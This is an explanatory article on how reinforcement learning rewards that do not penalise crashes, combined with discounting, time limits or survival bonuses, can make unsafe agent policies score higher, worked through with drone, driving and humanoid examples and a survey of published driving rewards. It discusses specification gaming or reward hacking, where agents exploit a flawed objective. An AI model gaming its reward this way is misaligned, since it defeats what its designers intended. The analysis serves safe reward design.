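# How reward functions that do not penalise terminal crashes can make unsafe policies look better than safe ones in reinforcement learning

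## Rewards, episodes and crashes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. Researchers have trained game players, walking robots and balloon navigators this way, and in each case somebody first had to write a rule that turns events into rewards.

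Many of these tasks can end in a crash, which means any failure that stops the attempt, such as a collision or a fall. A common design gives no penalty for a crash and simply resets the machine for another try. An agent that receives reward on every step still loses future reward when it crashes, but that loss can be too small to favour the safe policy. Suppose a drone inspecting a power line receives a little more reward per step when it flies close to the wire. At certain small levels of risk per step, a drone that hovers by the wire will nearly always hit it before a long flight is over, yet score higher than one that keeps its distance and never crashes. This can happen even when the software has no bugs and the learning algorithm works correctly.

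### The drone and the vocabulary

On each step, the drone is either at a safe distance from the line, which earns 1, or close to it, which earns 1.5 because close pictures show cracks and frayed strands that distant ones miss. The drone crashes only when it is close to the line, with a small chance p on each step, for example from a gust of wind. A crash ends the flight and adds no reward or penalty. Test flights last 1,000 steps unless the drone crashes sooner.

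A state is everything about the agent's situation at one step that affects what can happen next. For the drone, this includes its distance from the line, its speed and the wind. An action is what the agent does in that state. The drone can move closer to the line, hold its position or back away. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. Two policies matter most for the drone. One keeps it at a safe distance throughout, and the other holds it close to the line for as long as it stays in the air.

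An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, which for the drone is one flight. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Because gusts are random, the same policy can produce both long and short flights. Researchers therefore rank policies by their expected return, which is the average return over all the flights a policy might produce.

The sum may or may not be discounted. The discount factor, written gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by gamma once more. The discounted return is

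G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Gamma for the drone is 0.99. The next reward therefore counts in full, the following one at 99 per cent, the one after that at 99 per cent of 99 per cent. Discounting keeps the sum finite for a flight with no fixed end, which is one reason for its popularity. With gamma set to 1, the return is a plain total.

The discounted return and the undiscounted total can rank the same two policies differently, and the drone's surprising score is a discounted return. Published papers often don't make clear which of the two they use. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They treat a missing discount factor, or missing rules for when an episode ends, as a warning that the designers may not have thought the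 problem through.

Those rules matter because an episode can end in two ways. Termination is a real end, such as the drone hitting the line, after which the agent can earn nothing more. Truncation stops an episode at a time limit although the task could have gone on, as when the drone is still flying at step 1,000. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation of the Gymnasium library of training environments, gives task failure and a robot's fall as examples of termination. Older versions of the library reported every ending with a single signal, "done". The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the developers split this signal in two because many programs had been treating a time limit as a real end.

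The designer has to decide whether to treat some endings as terminations or truncations. If the drone's task were to collect what it can in exactly 1,000 steps, the last step would be a termination, and the state would have to include the time remaining. By the Farama Foundation's account, a flight that stops because the drone has reached the edge of the test field is a truncation, since the edge is a practical limit, not part of the task.

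### Why zero is a price

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. By convention, a state that terminates the episode has value zero. This is equivalent to the wrecked drone staying for ever in a state with a reward of zero on every step. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this equivalence for a very general class of agents in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They showed that every policy has the same value whether an agent's death is defined as receiving no further input or as entering an inescapable state with a reward of zero.

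If a reward function has no term for crashes, a crash earns zero, and the effect of that zero depends on what the agent would otherwise have earned. If ordinary steps bring positive rewards, a crash forfeits the rewards that would have followed, and this loss acts as an implicit penalty. If ordinary steps bring negative rewards (for using energy or time, for instance), a crash ends these losses, and the agent gets a higher total reward by crashing early.

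Martin and colleagues prove theorems about an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are non-negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain and immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward does not change how policies rank, because every policy collects the constant equally often. When an episode can end early, policies that last longer collect it more often, so adding a constant can change whether the agent avoids death or seeks it.

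Ordinary learning algorithms show the same reversal. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) added an offset to the rewards in simulated control tasks, making them all positive or all negative. In a task that required balancing a double pendulum, with terminal states valued at zero as usual, one algorithm averaged a return of about 5,500 in the positive version and about 36 in the negative one after 2,000 training episodes. A second algorithm averaged about 8,660 and 36. Returns in the positive version varied considerably between runs, but not enough to explain the gap. Kobayashi argues that zero is uninformative only when rewards average zero, which they rarely do in practice.

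All the drone's rewards are positive, so it always loses future reward by crashing. But the theorem about non-negative rewards covers only certain, immediate death, whereas the drone is choosing whether to accept a small chance of a crash on each step in exchange for 50% more reward. The lost reward acts as an implicit penalty, a side effect of other design decisions. Whether it is large enough to keep the drone away from the wire depends on p, gamma and the size of the bonus.

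The lack of a crash penalty does no harm in a standard exercise where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and a fall ends the episode without a penalty. Letting the pole lean never yields more than 1 per step, so the agent can only increase its return by keeping the pole up for longer. The drone's reward differs only in that it gives extra reward for being in the dangerous place.

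Many tasks end the episode at a crash without penalising it. According to *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), the standard benchmarks for continuous control end an episode when, for example, a two-legged figure loses its balance; the agent receives no further reward and starts again. Early termination typically speeds up training a great deal, which is a good reason to use it, but the paper also warns that it can do harm when a reward mixes positive and negative terms that are badly balanced. *SafeExplorer* (2026) includes a task for the Go1, a four-legged robot, in which the software offers a termination penalty but the main experiments leave it at zero. This does not make the reward a bad one, because no step in the task gives a negative reward that the robot could avoid by falling.

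### Three questions to keep apart

A reward function, together with a discount factor and a rule for when episodes end, ranks every policy in a given environment before any learning takes place. Knox and colleagues build on this point, noting that one can examine the ranking without choosing a learning algorithm and that even a perfect algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises. When a trained drone hits the wire, then, there are three separate questions to ask: whether the reward ranks the right policy first, whether it orders imperfect policies correctly, and whether training finds the top-ranked policy.

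People have to decide which policy is right. Hovering close might be sensible if drones cost next to nothing and power lines were indestructible, but the operator in this example wants the drone to keep its distance. Whether rewards of 1 and 1.5 rank that policy highest also depends on p, so the same rewards could be sound at a calm site and unsound at a windy one. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from a racing game, that a reward function cannot be judged apart from the environment in which the agent earns the reward.

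The ranking of imperfect policies matters because training often stops before reaching the best policy, and because a robot that learns while in use behaves imperfectly for much of its working life. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A driver who completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 4, and so ranks above the parked car. Many people would rank the parked car higher. Changing the return for a crash to −100 would produce that ranking, because the driver's expected return would fall to −1, and safe driving would still rank first. Two reward functions can therefore have the same best policy but rank the imperfect policies differently.

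A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on the history before it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task a designer may want to specify: a set of acceptable behaviours, an ordering over behaviours, and an ordering over the individual sequences of events that behaviour produces. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Markov rewards can still express many tasks, and nothing suggests that "stay away from the wire" is among the impossible ones. But a designer who keeps adjusting the reward values without success may be looking for a solution that does not exist.

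A reward may rank every policy as the operator would wish, and training may still produce a poor one, because the algorithm explored too little or the code failed to distinguish a crash from a time limit. The drone hits the wire just as it might under a faulty reward, but changing the reward would be the wrong fix. If the reward instead ranks the wrong policy first, better training makes the result worse. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly faulty objective, where a weaker one would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designer meant.

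Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. The term goes back at least to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published in 2018. The usual definition comes from the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues.

In the 2018 list, the term covers only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely second-rate. By that standard the drone is a borderline case, because it does take good pictures, whereas the boat in the racing game circled for points and never finished the course. Dharna and colleagues, who call the same thing "reward hacking", distinguish cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a bug or gap in its environment, though they grant that the boundary is fuzzy. The drone exploits no bug, and the policy of hovering by the wire could score highest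 even in a perfectly accurate simulator, which points to a fault in the reward.

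## Working out what a crash costs when the reward only stops

Take a policy that earns the same reward r on every step and crashes with the same probability p at the end of each one. Its expected discounted return, V, has two parts. The drone collects r now. Then, with probability 1 − p, it is still in the air and faces the same prospects as before, only one step later, so that future is worth γV. With probability p it has crashed, and the future is worth nothing. Hence

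V = r + γ(1 − p)V

and, solving for V,

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The cautious drone earns 1 per step and never crashes, so with γ = 0.99 its value V is 1 / 0.01 = 100. Of that, 1 comes from the current step and 99 from later steps. If an accident destroyed the drone at the end of this step, it would lose the 99. This loss is the implicit crash cost, and it equals γV.

The crash probability and the discount factor enter the formula only through the product γ(1 − p), because both can be read as describing the chance of surviving a step. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) points out this reading of the discount factor. With gamma at 0.99, a drone already faces a 1% chance of stopping at every step, whatever it does. A wire that adds another 0.2% makes little difference. It cuts the expected discounted number of steps from 100 to about 83, and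 the 50% higher reward on each step more than makes up for that.

### Comparing the drone's options

For comparison, we also let the drone dash between the wires, which earns 5 per step for ten steps and then always ends in a crash. We assume that the chance of crashing while flying close to the line is 0.01% per step at a calm site and 0.2% at a windy one.

The undiscounted total depends on the maximum length of the flight, N steps. The drone is still flying at step k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Multiplying this probability by r and summing over the N steps gives an expected total of r(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p. The probability of a crash during the flight is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

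| Policy | Discounted value | Undiscounted return over 1,000 steps | Chance of a crash per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 100 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Stay close, calm site (p = 0.01%) | 148.5 | 1,427.5 | 9.5% |
| Stay close, windy site (p = 0.2%) | 125.2 | 648.7 | 86.5% |
| Dash, then crash | 47.8 | 50 | 100% |

The discounted values are for a flight with no time limit. Stopping at step 1,000 hardly changes them, because with gamma at 0.99 the rewards the cautious drone earns after that step add about 0.004 to its discounted value.

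The dash comes last on both measures, as a designer who relies on termination would hope. But if its reward were about 10.5 per step, it would match the cautious policy even though it is certain to crash. The theorem by Martin and colleagues on avoiding certain death does not rule this out, because it covers only death on the next step.

At the windy site, the policy that stays close hits the wire on more than six flights in seven, yet it still scores a quarter more than the cautious policy. This is because most of the crashes come late, when gamma has already shrunk the rewards lost. Half of the cautious drone's discounted value comes from its first 69 steps, and only 13% of the close flights crash that early.

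Moving close for one step and then backing away gains the drone 0.5 but adds a 0.2% chance of losing 99, an expected loss of about 0.2. The gain is larger, so moving close raises the expected return. The drone faces the same choice at every step, so it stays close until it hits the wire.

Weighting a loss by its probability is sound, but 99 is the wrong loss to use. It measures the reward for the photographs the drone would have taken, which has no connection to the price of drones or power lines. If a crash costs the operator as much as 10,000 steps of safe inspection are worth, 99 is about a hundred times too small. It is still large enough to rank the dash last, because the dash is certain to crash, but when multiplied by a risk of 0.2% it is too small to outweigh a modest bonus. An explicit crash penalty can make up the difference, and its size has to depend on the same quantities.

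Tennenholtz and colleagues take a more optimistic view of termination. They study an agent whose episodes an outside observer can cut short, such as a passenger who stops a self-driving car. They stress that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. They also have some evidence, from a simulated driving game, that agents benefit from taking termination into account. Collecting coins in the game earned reward but made the observer more likely to stop the ride. Their method estimated the chance of being stopped and used it as a changing discount factor. It averaged a reward of 8.7, compared with 6.9 without the changing discount factor and 5.3 for a standard method that ignored termination.

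But those scores measure reward collected, not how often the passenger stopped the car. Collecting more reward and surviving longer still conflict when the risky place gives more reward per step, as with the drone, because the agent can then score higher while surviving for less time.

### The break-even crash rate

At what crash rate does the reward stop favouring the wire? Write r_near for the reward close to the line and r_far for the reward at a distance. The two policies have equal value when

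r_near / (1 − γ(1 − p)) = r_far / (1 − γ).

Solving for p gives the break-even crash rate,

p* = (1 − γ)(r_near − r_far) / (γ r_far).

For the drone, the break-even crash rate is 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.505% per step. The single-step argument gives the same answer, 0.5 / 99. Staying close scores higher than the cautious policy when its crash rate is below this threshold, and lower when it is above.

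A drone that crashes at the break-even rate of about half a per cent per step has a 99.4% chance of hitting the wire during a 1,000-step flight. So an operator who checks only that the cautious policy scores higher "at high risk" may be thinking of a much lower risk than the one at which it starts to do so.

Multiplying both rewards by the same factor does not change the break-even rate, because the future reward lost in a crash is multiplied by that factor too. Only the size of the bonus relative to the safe reward matters. Cutting the bonus from 50% to 10% would lower the break-even rate to about 0.1% per step. At that rate, a 1,000-step flight close to the line would still have a 64% chance of ending in a crash.

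The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that the drone can always back away. But wind comes in spells, and a drone that drifts too close may be unable to get away. In such cases the formula is a rough first check. It is useful mainly because it takes a minute and can reveal a reward that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### How discounting and short tests change the ranking

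Changing the discount factor, gamma, moves the break-even rate a long way even if the drone's rewards stay the same, although few people would think of gamma as a safety setting.

| Gamma | Implicit crash cost for the cautious drone | Break-even crash rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.51% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.05% |

The cautious policy ranks first when gamma is above about 0.996 at the windy site and above 0.9998 at the calm site. As gamma approaches 1, the break-even rate approaches zero, so an agent that gave full weight to an endless future would accept no crash risk for a bonus of this kind. A designer who chooses a gamma of 0.99 because it is the usual default is therefore also setting, without noticing, how much crash risk the agent will accept for a better photograph.

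Gamma applies per step, not per second. Suppose the engineers speed up the drone's controller from one decision a second to ten, leave gamma at 0.99 and divide the rewards so that the total per second stays the same. This apparently harmless change leaves the break-even crash rate at 0.505% per step, but because there are now ten steps in a second, the break-even rate per second rises from about 0.5% to about 5%, even though the wire and the wind have not changed.

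Most people report the undiscounted total when they test a trained policy, and at the windy site that total reverses the discounted ranking. The cautious policy earns 1,000 and the close one about 649, because the average close flight lasts only about 430 steps. An engineer who trains with gamma at 0.99 and tests with plain totals over 1,000 steps will therefore see the drone's test results get worse as the algorithm gets better at maximising its training objective. The cause is the difference between the two measures, although the engineer might naturally blame the algorithm.

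The problem is harder to notice at the calm site, because the close policy ranks first on both measures and nothing in the returns looks odd. Only a separate count of crashes would show that this policy crashes the drone in nearly one flight out of ten.

Short test flights also hide the problem at the windy site. Over 100 steps, the close policy earns an average of 136 and the cautious one earns 100, even though 18% of the close policy's flights crash. The close policy still earns more in tests of up to 437 steps. A laboratory that tests policies for two minutes can therefore pick the wrong one for an operator who will fly it for twenty, even if the measurements are accurate.

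If the time limit counts as a real end to the episode, a crash on the last step forfeits no reward, and a crash shortly before it forfeits little. A policy that can see the clock can therefore take more risk late in the episode. At the windy site, excluding the dash, the policy with the highest undiscounted total keeps its distance for 797 steps and then moves close for the last 203. It earns about 1,047 on average, more than the cautious policy, but crashes in a third of its flights. Dropping the discount factor therefore doesn't guarantee that safer policies rank higher, because a fixed end to the episode can also make late crashes count for little.

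### When every step costs something

All of this assumes that ordinary steps earn positive rewards. Designers who want a task done quickly often give a negative reward for each step instead. Suppose a drone receives −1 on every step until it reaches a goal 100 steps away, and a crash ends the episode with no extra penalty. Flying to the goal returns −100, but crashing at step 10 returns only −10 because it ends the penalties early. Discounting narrows this gap but does not close it. With gamma at 0.99, the returns are about −63 and −10.

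A large enough reward for arriving can rank the safe policy above the unsafe one. The reward would have to exceed 90 without discounting and about 146 with it, because discounting shrinks a reward received on the hundredth step to little more than a third of its size.

Subtracting 6 from the inspection drone's reward on every step has the same effect. Keeping a safe distance now earns −5 per step and has a value of −500. Staying close has a value of about −446 at the calm site and −376 at the windy one. The policies now rank by how soon they crash, so the dash, which came last before, comes first with −9.6.

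*Reward Redesign*, a documentation page from an automated driving project, describes one such case. The project trained a simulated car to keep a steady speed and a sensible gap in ring-road traffic. The reward consisted entirely of penalties for errors in speed, errors in spacing and hard use of the controls. At first, the simulator's built-in safety system hid the problem by overriding 99.1% of the car's commands. The agent had learned to accelerate constantly and leave the braking to the simulator.

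When the developers switched the safety system off, the car learned to collide early. They first blamed their safety measures and added emergency braking, then a filter on unsafe accelerations, but the collisions continued. They then calculated that driving lost about 0.5 reward per step, or 2,500 over an episode of 5,000 steps, while a collision incurred a single penalty of 1. By crashing at step 100, the car avoided losses of about 2,400. Discounting would not remove the incentive, because with gamma at 0.99 the avoided losses would still be about 50, fifty times the penalty.

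The page proposes dividing the total cost by its worst possible value and subtracting the result from 1, so that every step earns between 0 and 1 and a collision earns 0. The developers report that their safety filter, combined with penalties for bad spacing, works after this change, but the page gives no crash rates. The lopsided numbers make the diagnosis convincing, but the claim that an explicit collision penalty is no longer needed is less convincing. With positive rewards, a policy can no longer gain by crashing to avoid further costs, but the reward it loses in a crash may still be too small to deter it from taking a small risk, as happened with the inspection drone, whose rewards were positive from the start.

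In *SelfieDroneStick*, Alabachi, Sukthankar and Sukthankar (2019) built a drone that flies to a chosen spot and photographs its user. They warn that penalising the agent at each time step to make flights efficient could encourage it to crash to end the episode quickly. They did not penalise each step of ordinary flight, and gave a reward of −0.8 when the drone left its safe zone or lost sight of the user. They present such crashes as a risk to design around and do not say that their drone learned to crash.

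A result from November 2026 appears to show the same effect in a robot arm. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach a target without hitting two pillars. The basic reward on each step was minus the remaining distance to the target. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without a penalty for coming near the pillars ended up colliding every time. Hao does not explain this as an escape from negative reward, and other causes are possible, but the reward did give the arm an incentive to end the episode by colliding.

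In the main experiments, a collision did not end the episode. The arm learned to pass close to the pillars, coming within 9.6 mm of them when trained without the proximity penalty. This is more like the inspection drone's behaviour, because the shorter path runs along the edge of the hazard and a reward that changes only on contact gives no incentive to stay further away.

### Survival bonuses

The obvious remedy for negative rewards is to add a constant to every step on which the agent has not crashed. This is a survival bonus. In an undiscounted episode, a bonus of c adds c times the length of the episode to the return. With discounting, it adds

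c / (1 − γ(1 − p))

to the value of a policy that crashes with probability p per step. Long episodes therefore gain more than short ones. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, gives the example of a maze, where a large enough constant makes staying inside worth more than finding the exit.

Adding an offset to the drone's reward would leave the optimal policy unchanged if every flight were equally long, but a crash cuts a flight short, so the offset can change which policy is optimal. This effect is easy to overlook. Kobayashi remarks in passing that an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged, despite reporting experiments that show how badly one can disrupt learning.

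The ring-road project's fix is also a survival bonus, though it is not called one on the page. On every step, the agent receives 1 for not having crashed, minus a scaled cost. Reward functions learned from examples can acquire the same bias towards long or short episodes even if nobody chose to add a bonus.

At the windy site, a bonus of about 1.53 per step is enough to rank the inspection drone's cautious policy first. At the calm site, the bonus must be about 49.5 per step, because it has to make a flight so valuable that even a 0.01% risk of losing it outweighs half a point of extra reward.

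A bonus of that size can make staying on the ground look better than flying. If the drone could also sit on its landing pad and photograph nothing, it would earn 49.5 per step from the bonus alone, against 50.5 for safe inspection. The photographs account for only 2% of that 50.5. If flying at a safe distance carried a crash risk of just over 0.02% per step, staying on the pad would rank first.

Survival bonuses are standard in work on walking robots, where falling over is the usual crash. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots to move, includes a constant survival reward at each time step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested the effect of the bonus's size. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, ran each setting ten times, and scored all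 the trained policies without the bonus for a fair comparison.

The default bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the walker struggled to discover a basic gait and tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance but never took a step. The test used one learning algorithm on one simulated body, so the value 1 has no wider significance. It probably holds more generally that a bonus can fail by being too small or too large, and that the two failures look quite different.

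The best-documented case of standing still comes from *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018). The paper's method makes random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards the changes that score better. One of the test tasks was Humanoid-v1, in which a simulated human figure should learn to run. The reward function gives a survival bonus of 5 for every step on which the figure has not fallen, so a figure that stands still for 1,000 steps collects 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. The survival bonuses in this and similar tasks led the method to policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps.

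This also made some published scores hard to interpret. Researchers had counted the humanoid task as solved once a policy reached a set return, and Mania and colleagues cite thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 from earlier papers. A humanoid that stands still for half an episode reaches the lower threshold, and one that stands until the end and then falls forwards can score more than 5,000. Mania and colleagues did not consider such thresholds meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000 instead. They subtracted the survival bonus during training and tested the finished policies on the original reward.

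The best humanoid policies that Mania and colleagues found averaged more than 11,500, over twice what standing still earns. But the reward can rank imperfect policies below standing still. A half-trained figure that earns 2 per step for clumsy forward movement, on top of the bonus of 5, has to stay up for more than 714 steps to beat a figure that does nothing. Learning to run involves many falls at first, and each one forfeits the bonus for the rest of the episode. Mania and colleagues therefore describe the standing policies as likely local optima, meaning that small changes make them worse although much better policies exist elsewhere.

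Removing the bonus helped Mania and colleagues but hurt Reda and colleagues, so it is unclear whether a walking task should have one. Differences in their methods may explain the conflict. Mania and colleagues trained policies that always take the same action in a given state, which makes it easy to stand perfectly still. They suggest that the task designers probably added the bonus to help policies with random actions, which keep the body moving anyway. Reda and colleagues used an algorithm that adds random noise to its actions while it learns, but their walker still stood motionless when the bonus was 5. The two groups also used different simulators. A bonus that works with one algorithm may need changing for another, even if the ranking of policies is identical.

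Positive rewards can also cause trouble when an episode ends in success. If reward stops when the agent reaches the goal, the agent loses future reward by succeeding, just as it does by crashing. Alabachi and colleagues also warn that too much reward near the goal can make an agent linger there and never finish.

Their own reward seems to let a drone earn more by delaying success than by achieving it. As they describe it, the photography drone's position is scored between 0 and 1. A score above 0.85 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode as a success, while a score between 0.75 and 0.85 also earns 1 but lets the flight continue. A drone that stayed in that range could collect 1 on every remaining step of a 41-step episode. The finished system took about 8 seconds to fly each manoeuvre, so apparently either training did not settle on that policy or the drone could not hold its position precisely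 enough to benefit from it.

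## Checking which behaviour the reward prefers

The ring-road developers did not calculate how much reward their car lost by driving until it had learned to collide and two attempted repairs had failed. They could have made this calculation before training. Knox and colleagues turn it into two tests that need only the reward function, a few estimates about a typical trip and some arithmetic.

### Scoring three trips

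The tests compare the returns of three imagined trips: G(crash), where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; G(idle), where it never leaves its parking space; and G(success), where it arrives safely. A reward passes the first test if G(crash) is lower than G(idle), because Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain collision. If G(crash) is higher, the second test is unnecessary.

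A reward that passes may still accept far too much risk, because real trips are gambles, not certain crashes. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The reward values this gamble and the parked car equally when

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

The p that solves this equation is the indifference point. A car with a better chance of success than p scores higher by driving, and one with a worse chance scores higher by staying parked. Rearranging the equation gives

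p / (1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle)).

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash. The right side is what the car loses if the gamble fails, divided by what it gains if the gamble succeeds. Each crash also adds half a trip of its own, so the distance driven per collision at the indifference point is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

Knox and colleagues convert to kilometres because people have some sense of how often a car should crash, but very little sense of whether a penalty of 10 is large.

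One of their cases is a reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 to train a car to cross intersections. The car loses 0.01 on every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it collides and gains 1 if it reaches the far side. Knox and colleagues take the crossing to be about 20 metres long and to last 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A car that does not move runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The three returns are therefore

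- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- stay put: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- cross safely: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

The crash ranks last, so the reward passes the first test. For the second, a crash loses 9.1 and a safe crossing gains 1.8, so driving and staying put break even at about five safe crossings per crash, or p = 0.835. With 20-metre crossings, that is one collision about every 110 metres. Under this reward, a car that crashed slightly less often than that would score higher by driving than by staying put.

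The time limit also affects which behaviour the reward prefers, because a longer limit makes waiting look worse and crashing look better by comparison. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at intersections where the car's view was blocked. If everything else stays the same, a motionless car loses 3 instead of 1, and the tolerated distance between collisions falls from 110 metres to about 47.

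### What the survey found

Knox and colleagues chose ten of the 19 papers in their survey to examine closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, termination rules and time step, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details. A collision appeared to be impossible in one task, which left nine rewards to score.

Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven came from a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply, but the other six were for driving on simulated roads. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the chosen ten, but expected a similar proportion to fail, based on reading them.

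Most of the failing rewards included a collision penalty, but it was tiny compared with the reward for driving. A 2018 system called CIRL deducted 100 for hitting a vehicle, but it also added the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h, the car recovered the penalty in less than a fifth of a second. The survey estimated that driving halfway along a 1 km route and then crashing returned 16,900, while staying parked returned 0. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 deducted 2 for straying fully into the other lane but only 0.00002 for a collision that destroyed the car.

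Including a collision penalty therefore does not guarantee that the reward prefers safe behaviour. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most frequently used terms in driving rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out that a penalty set by hand is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms.

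The two rewards that passed the first test did badly on the second. The stricter of them, for driving through crowds, had an indifference point of about 1 km per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by taking the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group, the highest of any, and multiplying it by 37 to account for the alcohol. All nine rewards tolerated more frequent crashes than that, and even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many.

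The human figures are rough, and two things exaggerate the gap. Police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count. They also cover all kinds of road, whereas the crowd-driving task took place on maps 40 metres across and full of pedestrians. Correcting for both might shrink the gap by a factor of ten, or conceivably a hundred, but is very unlikely to shrink it by 2,000. Knox and colleagues also had to guess some speeds and route lengths. They invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the broad result to hold.

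Eight groups described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. That procedure tests the reward and the algorithm together, so the car can drive tolerably well even if the reward would rank a much more dangerous car above a parked one. These were also research systems in simulators, where a crash injures nobody, so a lenient reward did no direct harm. It would do harm if people treated it as a definition of good driving.

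### The drone and the discount factor

Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations, on the grounds that the undiscounted sum of rewards is the usual measure for a task with a definite end, but nearly all the papers they surveyed discounted rewards during training. Discounting makes little difference in the intersection task because the whole crossing takes only 20 steps. With gamma at 0.99, the tolerated distance rises from 0.11 km per collision to about 0.14 km.

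For the inspection drone, whose flights last 1,000 steps, the choice of safe option reverses the conclusion. The method requires a safe option that the agent can be certain of getting. For the drone, this is a full flight at a safe distance rather than staying parked, and the gamble is a flight close to the wire.

| | Plain total | Discounted, gamma 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the wire, crash at step 500 | 750 | 149 |
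| Safe distance for the whole flight | 1,000 | 100 |
| Close to the wire, no crash | 1,500 | 150 |

The drone's reward passes the first test when rewards are summed without discounting, but fails it with discounting. A flight that is certain to hit the wire at step 500 then scores about 50% more than a complete, safe flight, because the rewards lost after the crash are worth almost nothing when discounted back to take-off.

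The plain total also does poorly on the second test. A failed gamble loses 250 and a successful one gains 500, so the gamble breaks even at one successful close flight for every two crashes, or one collision per 1,000 steps flown. (This assumes every crash happens at the halfway point, which is an approximation. With a constant risk per step, slightly more of the crashes come early, and the exact break-even point is a 42% chance of surviving the flight, not 33%.) The operator from the earlier example, who thinks a crash is as bad as losing 10,000 steps of safe inspection, would want more than 20 successful flights per crash.

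It is worth running the tests on both totals, because a reward can pass on one and fail on the other.

### The case for a small penalty

Knox and colleagues raise an objection to their own tests. Early in training, an agent crashes on nearly every trip. If the reward penalises collisions heavily, the agent will correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous to use, and it will stop driving. It then gathers no more driving experience, so it never improves. On this view, an agent can learn to drive in practice only if its reward penalises crashes less than safety would require.

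The best evidence for leniency comes from Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, who deliberately kept the crash penalty small and trained a strong driver in CARLA. Their reward on each step is

r = (route completed × penalty factors) − T.

The first term is the percentage of the route that the car covered during that step, so a full route is worth 100, however long it takes. The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce this progress when the car breaks a softer rule. For example, the speeding factor falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it. Driving on the pavement or in the oncoming lanes also sets a factor to 0. Because these penalties multiply progress rather than subtract from it, they can never make driving worth less than standing still.

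Serious failures end the episode. They include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and staying at or below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. T is an extra deduction at the end of the episode, set to 1 for collisions and running red lights and 0 for everything else. Jaeger and colleagues write that T must be small enough that the agent is not penalised early in training for starting to drive. With T at 1, an agent that covers just over 1% of its route before hitting something scores more than one that stays still.

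Jaeger and colleagues tested the trained planner on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. Roach and Think2Drive are earlier planners trained by reinforcement learning, and Jaeger and colleagues retrained both. PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules.

| Planner | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collision rate | Pedestrian collision rate |
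|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 73 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| CaRL | 64 | 82% | 0.36 | 0.01 |
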